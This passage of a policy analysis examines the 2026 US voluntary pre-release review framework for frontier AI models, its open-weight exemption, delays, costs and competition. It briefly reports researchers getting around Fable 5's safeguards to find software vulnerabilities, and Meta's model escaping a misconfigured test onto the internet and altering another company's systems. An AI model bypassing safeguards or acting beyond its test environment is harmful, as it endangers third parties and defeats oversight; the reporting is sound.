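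### Choosing trusted partners

At least some trusted partners are probably already the labs' customers, and early access could help a lab keep them. A bank that has spent several weeks connecting a new model to its systems, training staff and checking the results will be reluctant to repeat that work for a rival model. The label "trusted partner" might also appeal to a company that wants to be seen as important to national security.

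Early access for favoured customers is common in the software business, and an exempt open developer can offer it without asking anyone, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. An open developer cannot offer the government's involvement, but that involvement has drawbacks for closed labs. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating in July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and described this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. If a lab has to clear its customer list with officials, a valuable customer may have to wait. Axios reported in August that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as partners.

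The advantage is probably greatest in cybersecurity. A security company that gets a powerful model a month early can find flaws that its competitors will miss, and it has reason to stay with the lab that supplied the model. A few weeks matter less in other markets. The government has withheld the partners' names, so outsiders cannot check which industries they come from or whether they later bought more from the lab.

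### Early sight of the rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration was also engaging with "many more". The edits are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the three labs asked for anything that would hurt their rivals. They could have been correcting technical errors or objecting to limits on their own staff.

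Accounts of the 4 August briefing differ on how exclusive it was. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended, while Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" were also there. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. These accounts are compatible if a few small companies were invited and most were not. At least one powerful publisher of open models, Nvidia, attended, but it earns its money from chips and has different interests from an independent open lab.

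A coalition of 28 organisations raised the issue in a letter to President Trump on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The coalition asked the administration to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that security might require withholding some parts.

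The letter states as fact that a confidential framework "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs". It says more cautiously that sharing the framework only with the largest companies "may" distort the structure of the market, enable regulatory capture and entrench the use of those companies' models. It gives no example of a lab that lost a customer, and it doesn't say that buyers mistake review for approval. The letter objects to the framework's secrecy and doesn't ask the government to start reviewing open models, so publishing the framework would largely resolve the objection even if open models remained exempt.

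The complaints Nolan reported a month earlier go further, because they concern the exemption itself. Some people argued that exempting open models could push customers towards closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan does not name any lab that said this, and also reports the opposite view, that companies trying to catch up with the leaders could benefit from facing fewer obstacles. Some of the article's wording about market structure and entrenchment is very close to the September letter's, and the article quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation on another point. The article and the letter may therefore share a source, so it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence.

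The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* argues that review is a compliance cost, and that a company which knows what a review involves can plan for it while others have to guess. This applies most clearly to a closed lab that expects to be covered soon but was not invited to the briefing. An exempt open developer has nothing to comply with yet, but it would suffer if the government extended the framework to open models at short notice, because its closed rivals would already have secure storage, access logs and experienced staff. This is a real concern because there are plans to add open models once they reach the frontier.

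The companies at the briefing may not have learned much, however. According to Mitchell, some in the industry felt that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble. A participating lab can at least ask the officials questions, and it learns more from each review. This experience is likely to matter more than having read a seven-page document, and publishing the document would not give other developers that experience.

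### Is there evidence of an effect on sales?

Closed labs publicize government testing of their models. Google announced on 21 July that officials had received early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini noted. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The labs evidently think the testing reflects well on them. But such statements are also aimed at regulators, journalists and the labs' own employees, and they do not show that any customer chose a model because of them.

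Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions who gave a different reason for taking part, saying that the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That goodwill could matter a lot to a company whose next model might face export controls, even if customers never heard about the review. The advantage would come from officials rather than from the market, and open developers would need it less as long as the government did not interfere with their releases.

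None of the critics who predict an endorsement effect cites sales figures, a lost contract or a survey of buyers. TechTarget's advice suggests that review could raise trust, but it also gives no data. The prediction is still plausible, particularly for cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. The framework was only four months old in early December, and large organisations often take longer than that to choose a supplier.

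Comparing sales of reviewed and unreviewed closed models would be a better test for an endorsement effect than comparing sales of closed and open models. The labs most likely to be reviewed also have some of the most capable models, and customers may prefer them for that reason alone. The unreviewed closed models may include those of Meta and SpaceX. If cautious customers switched from unreviewed to reviewed closed models after August, by more than differences in price and performance could explain, that would be good evidence of an endorsement effect. Asking those customers why they switched would also help, because they might have wanted the security improvements or early access rather than the government's apparent approval.

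## What does review cost the closed labs, and do exempt open models gain from it?

The opposite worry is that exemption favours open developers, because they can launch as soon as they are ready while closed labs wait for review. In *The White House sets open weights free*, Tech Brew described the August framework as a possible win for the open-weight camp and guessed that it would please Nvidia's Jensen Huang more than Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

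Open developers would gain much only if review meaningfully delayed closed models and customers bought open models in the meantime, and neither is certain.

### How long closed labs waited in 2026

The clearest delay was to GPT-5.6, a series of three OpenAI models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day and released the models to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

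OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The government approved customers one at a time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). Axios reported that CAISI meanwhile ran more tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official told Axios that companies alone decide when to release their models and that no permission was "required or granted".

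OpenAI lost less than 13 days of sales because the partners could already use the models. But the government had seen the models before 26 June, and OpenAI has not said whether that delayed the preview. The request also came five weeks before the August framework was complete, so this case may be a poor guide to later reviews. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the next review to be "much smoother" now that the company understood the process, according to Fortune (2026).

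OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, took longer to arrive, but mostly for reasons other than government review. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's development, three days after officials had briefed companies on the August framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI was following its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

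OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delays to the company's work on protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. The government reviewed Astra too, and Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said officials had not asked for any changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

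A full 30-day review that started on 7 August would have ended on 6 September, three days after the release, so the government must have started earlier or taken less than 30 days. Either way, there is no sign that OpenAI finished its own safety work and then had to wait for officials.

No known report gives the time the government spent on any closed model released since Astra, or describes a lab postponing a launch because of a review. Labs have some reason to keep quiet about short delays, since complaining could annoy the officials who will see their next model. The record so far consists of one visible delay of about two weeks, before the framework existed, and one review under the framework that may have added no delay.

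### Why the Anthropic order was different

The longest interruption of the summer came from export controls, not voluntary review. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both under export controls, after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities.

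Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

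Anthropic was legally required to comply with the order. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the company no longer needed a licence to export the models. The order also came after the models' release, so it was not pre-release review. Adding its 18 days to the 13 for GPT-5.6 would give a misleading total for the delay caused by pre-release review.

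The episode still matters for competition, because customers couldn't use Anthropic's best public model while weaker rivals stayed on sale. Anthropic found that several of those rivals, including Kimi K2.7 from the open developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) to get Fable 5 back on the market. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often, so some of the disruption continued after the controls ended.

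### The costs besides delay

A lab under review also has to pay for staff, computing power and security. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It hasn't published the cost. A company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue can probably afford it easily, but the same number of engineers might be half of a small closed lab's safety team.

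The August framework's reported conditions, including secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use of the model, could also slow research. If a lab keeps working on its next model during the review, a 30-day launch delay makes each release a month later but does not lengthen the time between releases.

Lost research time adds up across reviews. If the access limits slowed a lab's research by a tenth during each 30-day review, the lab would lose three days of progress per model. With four reviewed models a year, it would be 12 days further behind its original schedule after one year and 24 after two. These figures are illustrative, because no lab has reported how much the limits slow it down. Some of the precautions may also add little delay, because a lab might take them anyway. OpenAI, for example, put Astra in isolated testing environments and paused some internal work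 on it under its own rules.

### How far open models are behind

A month's delay matters more if open models are close behind. Researchers usually measure this gap, called the frontier lag, as the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model to score at least as well.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers this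 result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But it warned that open models might not match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

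Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into an index. On that index, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Individual scores are uncertain (the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159), so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

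The lag was longer on cyber tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to an October estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and strongly supports open AI. The estimate uses data from METR, an evaluation group, on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Claude Opus 4.6 has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have the same chance with a task of about seven hours.

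These sources disagree about whether open models are closing the gap. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch's overall estimate of the gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and Mozilla says the gap resets with every release cycle.

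These estimates all measure the lag from public release, so they depend partly on how long closed labs hold their models back. If every closed lab waited an extra month, the measured lag could shrink by a month without any open model improving. Epoch's October cyber figure, the first of these estimates to follow several months of government involvement, shows no obvious sign of such a drop. But it uses different tests from the earlier estimates, so it cannot rule out an effect of a few weeks.

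### What 30 days does to a four-month lead

Suppose a closed lab has a model ready on day 0, and open developers will match it on day 120. Without review, the lab can sell the model for 120 days before it has an equal open rival. If review delays the launch to day 30 and the open developers keep working at the same pace, the lab has only 90 days, a quarter less. If its lead were seven months, or 210 days, the same delay would shorten it by a seventh.

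Open developers may also learn from the closed model. They can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation, or study what it does well and work out how to copy it. They cannot start until they can use the model. If they depended on it entirely, a 30-day delay to its release would also delay them by 30 days, and they would match the closed model on day 150. The lab would start selling later but would still have a 120-day lead.

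| Effect of review | Closed model launches | Open models match it | Lead on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |
| 30-day delay, open developers work independently | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |
| 30-day delay, half of their progress depends on the closed model | Day 30 | Day 135 | 105 days |
| 30-day delay, all of it depends on the closed model | Day 30 | Day 150 | 120 days |
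| Review runs alongside the lab's own testing | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |

When a review causes a real delay, the middle rows are probably closest to the truth. Open developers do their own research, but some also appear to use distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 scored 32% at developing exploits while the leading US models averaged about 76%. A developer that relies heavily on distilling closed models gains little from being exempt, because each delay to those models also delays its own next model.

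The last row seems to fit Astra best. If a lab needs four weeks for its own safety tests and gives the government the model when they begin, a 30-day review delays release by two days at most. A lab that tests for only one week would have to wait about three more weeks. Review therefore delays careful labs less than hasty ones. But officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes it harder to run both sets of tests at the same time.

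### Who sells more while a closed model waits

A lab whose new model is delayed can still sell its previous one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 64 days before the limited preview of GPT-5.6 began. If GPT-5.5 had a typical lead of 120 days over open models, it would have stayed ahead of them for another 56 days, longer than the actual 13-day delay or a full 30-day one.

A customer who needs the strongest model and can't wait is likely to try another closed lab first. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the top four models on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. A delay at OpenAI would therefore help Anthropic and Google before it helped most open developers, if those two labs' models were on sale. Anthropic's Fable 5 was not on sale during the first few days of the GPT-5.6 preview, when the export controls were still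 in force. Meta and SpaceX could also benefit if, as reporters expect, the framework does not cover their closed models.

On that index, though, Mozilla put the best open model only three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. Some customers must be nearly indifferent between the two, and a month without the newest closed model could lead them to choose the open one.

Many other customers choose open models for reasons that a month's delay would not affect, such as lower cost and the ability to keep data on their own machines. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The obstacles to using open models are often practical too. In a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, more developers named infrastructure costs (27%) or security,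 privacy or compliance (26%) as a challenge than named poor model performance (17%).

Open developers are unlikely to gain much from their exemption at present, because review would have to delay most of the leading closed labs, repeatedly and by much more than two weeks, before many customers had a new reason to switch to open models. Nobody has yet published sales figures showing such a switch.

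### Would a developer publish weights to avoid review?

If only closed models face review, a developer can avoid it by publishing its weights. Meta might face this choice, since it releases both open and closed models. It became known for its open Llama models but kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. On 9 July it launched a closed successor, Muse Spark 1.1, along with its first paid service for developers, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Soon afterwards it published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and planned an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

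Meta had little review to avoid, though the timing might suggest it was trying to. Muse Spark 1.1 was behind the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on one coding measure (Fortune, 2026), and Meta's own tests found it within safe margins on cyber risks (PPC Land). The framework might well not have covered it even as a closed model. Constellation Research instead offers commercial reasons, namely that the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted more control over their models.

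Meta's next decision is also hard to explain as an attempt to avoid review. When it released Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest model so far, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company that published weights mainly to avoid review would be most eager to publish those of its strongest model, since officials are most likely to want to review that one. Meta seems more willing to publish the weights of models that competitors have already surpassed.

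Suppose a closed model would earn $100 million a month for six months, until its successor replaces it. A 30-day review would cost the lab one month's revenue, or $100 million. If the lab publishes the weights instead, it launches on time, but other companies can host the same model and charge less. Publishing earns the lab more only if it loses less than $100 million of the $600 million to those companies, or about 17%. If the review lasted 13 days, like the GPT-5.6 preview, the limit would be about 7%.

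The leading labs could easily lose more than that. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly seven times Z.ai's price for GLM-5.3. Part of the difference reflects Sol's greater ability, but part of it depends on OpenAI's control over who sells the model. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open developers have had trouble raising money from investors because their weights are free.

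A developer that publishes weights also gives up control of the model after release. Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back within three weeks because it could add a new classifier for every user at once.

The incentive to publish weights is stronger for a company that earns little from selling access to its models. A chip maker or a social media company might lose only a small part of its income by publishing them, so the chance to avoid even a short review delay could persuade it to do so. Such a company may have wanted to publish the weights anyway, in which case the exemption removes a possible obstacle but doesn't change its decision.

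Labs may also have a cheaper way to avoid review. An open developer can sell a model through its own service before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. If the August framework treats a model as open once the developer has promised to publish, a lab could launch without review, charge closed-model prices for several months and release the weights only when rivals had caught up. If it treats the model as closed until the weights are public, this would not work, but genuine open developers that host their models first would face review. It is unclear from the published accounts which reading is right.

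## Would including open models slow American open development?

The White House has reportedly considered extending the August framework to open models that reach the frontier. Opponents fear this would slow American open development, because a review that is a very small burden for a large closed lab could be a serious one for a small open-model developer. Whether they are right depends mainly on which developers the review would cover.

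### The argument for keeping open models out

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, defended the exemption two days after officials described it to companies. In *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argued that mandatory testing would favour the largest companies because they can absorb months of legal and compliance costs that smaller developers cannot. He also thought China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower, more expensive and less predictable to release.

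DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, made a similar objection in its newsletter in May, before the June order. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argued that a standard set of tests would be good for the industry, but that the market should develop it rather than the government. The editors expected that compulsory tests would put US developers behind foreign ones and might hurt open-source competitors through regulatory capture, where a rule is shaped to serve the firms it governs more than the public.

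Both articles are about compulsory testing, which the June order does not authorise. A voluntary review costs a participant just as much, but a small developer could decline. How much that helps depends on whether officials would hold a refusal against the developer. Executives at the closed labs already think bypassing the review would be risky.

Neither article gives figures, but several parts of the argument hold up well. One is that a review takes up roughly as many staff at a company of 200 as at a company of 5,000.

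Open developers also tend to publish many versions of a model. Reflection released its first model, Beam, in a standard version and several "quantised" ones, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) also lists a small companion model that speeds Beam up and recipes for fine-tuning it. If officials reviewed every version separately, the fixed cost of a review would recur for each one.

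A reviewer may also demand more of an open model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. To take invented numbers, suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $20 million of harm a month. If a closed lab would fix the flaw within a month, the expected harm is $1 million. If downloaded copies would keep the flaw in circulation for two years, the expected harm is $24 million. To make the open model no riskier than the closed one, an official would have to get the chance of a flaw down to about 0.2%. A cautious official could therefore reasonably keep testing an open model long after approving a closed one.

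Oktenli argues that a test of an open model could be obsolete within days, because users fine-tune the model, combine it with other tools and create thousands of variants. He adds that the test could still leave users with a misleading "government-approved glow". He is right about tests of safeguards, but hospitals and banks could still use a capability test as a warning of what attackers could do with the model.

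Unclear rules could deter investors, who have to pay for training long before a model is ready. They wouldn't know whether a review will apply to the model, how long it will take, or what happens if the model does badly. Open developers are more exposed to this than closed ones, because some of them already have trouble raising money for a product that others can download free.

There is no sign yet that the prospect of testing has stopped a large open release. Meta, Reflection and Amazon all published new weights between October and December, after the first reports that testing might be extended to open models. These releases are only weak evidence that it doesn't deter developers. The companies had probably committed most of the money before those reports, and a developer that expects a review next year has a reason to publish this year.

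### The same cost for two developers

No developer has said what a review costs. Suppose one costs $2 million for staff, computing power and secure storage, and that a large closed lab earns $20 billion a year while an open start-up earns $40 million.

| Hypothetical developer | Yearly revenue | One review ($2 million) | Six reviews ($12 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed lab | $20 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.06% of revenue |
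| Open start-up | $40 million | 5% of revenue | 30% of revenue |

As a share of revenue, the start-up gives up 500 times as much as the lab. It could probably cope with one release a year, but with six it might have to publish fewer models or stop altogether.

Six full reviews would be close to the worst case. A quantised edition usually performs slightly worse than the standard one, so a reviewer who had tested the standard edition could simply confirm that the others were no more dangerous. If one release had a full review and the other five had checks costing $200,000 each, the start-up would pay $3 million, or 7.5% of its revenue. How officials treat variants therefore matters about as much to a small developer as whether they include open models.

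Revenue is also a poor measure of what some start-ups can afford. Reflection's main computing contract costs $150 million a month, or about $5 million a day. A $2 million review would cost about as much as ten hours of computing, and six reviews would cost less than two and a half days of it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection has around 230 staff, so losing ten engineers to a review for a month would be noticeable but not crippling.

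Delay would probably hurt a company like that more than the direct cost. Reflection presented Beam on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October. A 30-day review starting on the day of the presentation would have ended on 4 November, 19 days after the actual release. Reflection would have paid about $95 million for computing in those 19 days, but most of that money would not have been wasted, because the company could have used the time to train its next model.

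Reflection would not have lost much income if testing had delayed Beam. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection's own hosted service was free during a public test and that the company had not yet set a price. Losing customers to another open model during the delay would have been more serious. Meta had published a larger open model the day before Beam came out.

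### Should publishing weights change a developer's duties?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption is a mistake. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that publishing weights is a business decision and should not excuse a company from the duty to reduce a model's risks. He opposes banning open models as a class but wants any review to include them.

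MacCarthy's main example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in holding that version to a lower standard just because people could download it.

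This argument is partly persuasive, since the two versions come from the same company and probably share many faults. It is less clear that a government review would have helped, because the accident happened during testing and a review would add more testing. Reporters also doubted that the August framework would cover Meta's models even when they were closed.

MacCarthy also answers the objection that users can remove the safeguards from an open model. He replies that people can also remove them from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. A closed lab can watch for such attempts, but MacCarthy has a point, because safeguards that a determined attacker can remove may still stop a careless or impulsive user.

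He goes further than most supporters of inclusion by proposing that the government ban models that fail the tests. He accepts that some people would still get the weights, but he thinks a ban would reach the sites that distribute them, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that run the models, and that ordinary businesses would then avoid them.

A ban would change the economics much more than a $2 million fee. A closed lab whose model failed could add a filter and try again, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An open developer could do the same for its hosted service, but not for weights that run on other people's machines, so it would have to retrain the model or keep it closed. Investors in an open start-up would have to consider the risk that it could not publish its main product after months of training. MacCarthy does not discuss this or estimate what a review would cost a small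 developer.

Meta published Muse Spark Open, apparently the model MacCarthy had in mind, on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. So Meta did test the model before publishing it, but it judged the results itself and released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

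Oktenli would keep the exemption but ask more of open developers. He wants the government to publish which kinds of capability concern it. Developers would release repeatable tests, details of their training and a "hash" of each model, a digital fingerprint that shows whether two files are identical. A buyer could then check that a test result applied to the copy they were using. The government would focus its testing on high-risk systems in use, including the tools and network access that the model has.

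These suggestions are useful, and most of them would cost a developer less than a review. Testing systems in use would help a power company run an open model safely, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from misusing one on private servers, because criminals don't submit their systems for testing. The June order mainly addresses that kind of misuse.

Oktenli concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption based on how a developer distributes its model. If an open model could hack as well as a closed one that officials review, his principle would seem to require scrutiny of both. He and MacCarthy may therefore disagree less about which models are dangerous than about whether testing open models before release is useful.

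### Would a high threshold spare most open models?

Supporters of inclusion also reply that small developers have little to fear if the review covers only the most capable models. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models did not yet match the best American ones. If that is still true, a high capability threshold would exempt most open models.

Three American releases from late 2026 allow a rough check. When Amazon (2026) released its open model Ergo on 1 December, it published the scores of 13 open and closed models on 12 tests of coding, science and office work. Three of the tests are Amazon's own, which may slightly inflate Ergo's results. None of the tests covers hacking, and the government's benchmark is classified and could rank the models differently.

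Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, on all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, beat Ergo on nine of them. So the first closed model to match Ergo overall probably came out between those dates, which puts Ergo three to seven months behind closed models.

Beam was much weaker. It did worse than GPT-5.5 on 11 of the 12 tests, so it was at least about six months behind when its weights came out. On Amazon's main set of software tasks, Beam solved 26%, compared with 65% for Ergo and 81% for GPT-6 Astra. Muse Spark Open solved 28% and did worse than GPT-5.5 on eight of the 12 tests.

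| Open model | Weights published | Distance from the closed frontier | Developer | Known government test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | About six months or more on most tests | Meta, one of the largest technology companies | None |
| Beam | 16 October | About six months or more on nearly all tests | Reflection, a start-up valued at $25 billion | None |
| Ergo | 1 December | Three to seven months | Amazon, one of the largest technology companies | None |

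Other evidence suggests that Beam is well short of the frontier. Reflection itself reported scores similar to those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (Nusca, 2026, *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*). FutureSearch found that Beam ranked 11th of the 12 open models on the Artificial Analysis index. Reflection markets Beam mainly on efficiency, claiming that it needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of comparable models (Pogorelec, 2026, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*).

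No government tests of these models are publicly known, which is consistent with the exemption. Officials may have tested one privately, but closed labs like to publicise such work, and an open developer would probably do the same.

If the threshold were set at the level of GPT-6 Astra, officials would probably have reviewed none of the three. If it were set at the level of GPT-5.5, they would have reviewed Ergo but not Beam and, on most tests, not Muse Spark Open. So the reply holds for now, and Amazon, which can easily afford a review, would be the first of these developers to face one.

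A review of Beam would have done little for security, because attackers could already download a model that was, by Reflection's own account, about as capable. Z.ai had published that model, GLM-5.2, four months earlier, on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Z.ai did not have to wait for those tests before releasing the model.

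However, a threshold may not protect start-ups for long. In Amazon's comparison, Inkling 2 Small, an open model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, solved 51% of the software tasks, close to GPT-5.5's 55%, and beat GPT-5.5 on half of the 12 tests. Nvidia is far richer, but its Nemotron 3 Ultra solved only 4% of the software tasks. A threshold near GPT-5.5's level could therefore apply to a start-up's model before it applied to one from Nvidia or Meta.

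Open models also keep improving, so a fixed threshold would cover more of them each year. GLM-5.2 matched February's best closed models on the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks. If Beam really is level with GLM-5.2, it was eight months behind the best closed models when it was released in October. A developer that stayed eight months behind would match GPT-6 Astra's September level in about May 2027.

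### Which open developers could afford a review?

Amazon, Meta and Nvidia could easily pay for many reviews. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three among the 12 companies with published policies on dangerous capabilities, and they already do some of the work a review would involve. For example, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tested the company's Nova 2.0 Lite model for risks from weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research. A government review would partly repeat such tests, though officials might want more access and better security than the company would choose.

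These companies can afford a review, but they earn most of their money elsewhere and could stop publishing weights if review became too much trouble. Meta already keeps its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). If a few companies stopped publishing weights, that could set back American open development more than the fees would.

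A company could not avoid the review by keeping its model closed, because a closed model of the same ability would be reviewed too. The review would give it a reason to prefer a closed release only if officials were slower or stricter with open models. Extra demands on open models, made because their release cannot be recalled, are therefore a bigger threat to open development at such companies than including open models in the review.

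Reflection is in between. It has raised billions of dollars, and besides its SpaceX contract it signed a $1 billion computing deal in July, according to Fortune's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). It can afford the direct cost of a review but needs to show results quickly. FutureSearch notes that either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Reflection could manage a predictable 30-day wait, but if the review had no fixed end, it might have to keep paying for computing, or give it up, without knowing when it could publish.

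The fixed cost would be hardest on small teams that build on other people's models. Few of them could afford to train a model near the frontier, but they can download one and fine-tune it, so a high threshold might not protect them. Z.ai needed only fine-tuning to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Even without Z.ai's resources, a security start-up with 20 employees might one day improve a public model enough to cross the threshold, and then face a review that cost more than the fine-tuning.

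## Can US review reach Chinese open models?

A small American team that fine-tunes an open model may well be using a Chinese one. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The US government tests these models, but it cannot make their developers wait for the results before release.

### Why the framework does not bind Chinese developers

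Voluntary review depends on the US government's leverage over a lab. An American lab has reasons to cooperate because officials can restrict its exports, as they did with Anthropic, and its staff and most important customers are in the United States. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have much less to lose and less use for the US government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a source familiar with the discussions told Axios. A Chinese lab could still volunteer, but it would have to give American security agencies an unreleased model.

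Under the current exemption, American closed labs go through review while Chinese open models reach the same customers without it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Any boost has probably been small so far, since the only visible delay to a closed model lasted about two weeks.

Extending review to American open models could help Chinese developers more than reviewing closed models does. If a new closed model is unavailable, customers can usually buy one from another closed lab. But customers who need to run a model on their own machines can't use a closed lab's model instead, and the nearest substitute for a delayed American open model is often a Chinese one. Anyone waiting for Reflection's Beam, for example, could already have downloaded GLM-5.2, which was about as capable.

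Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies also warned in a July open letter that restricting open models would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Hedlin argues that abandoning American open development altogether would have the same effect. A 30-day review is much milder than either measure, so it would presumably drive away fewer users.

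### How widely people use Chinese open models

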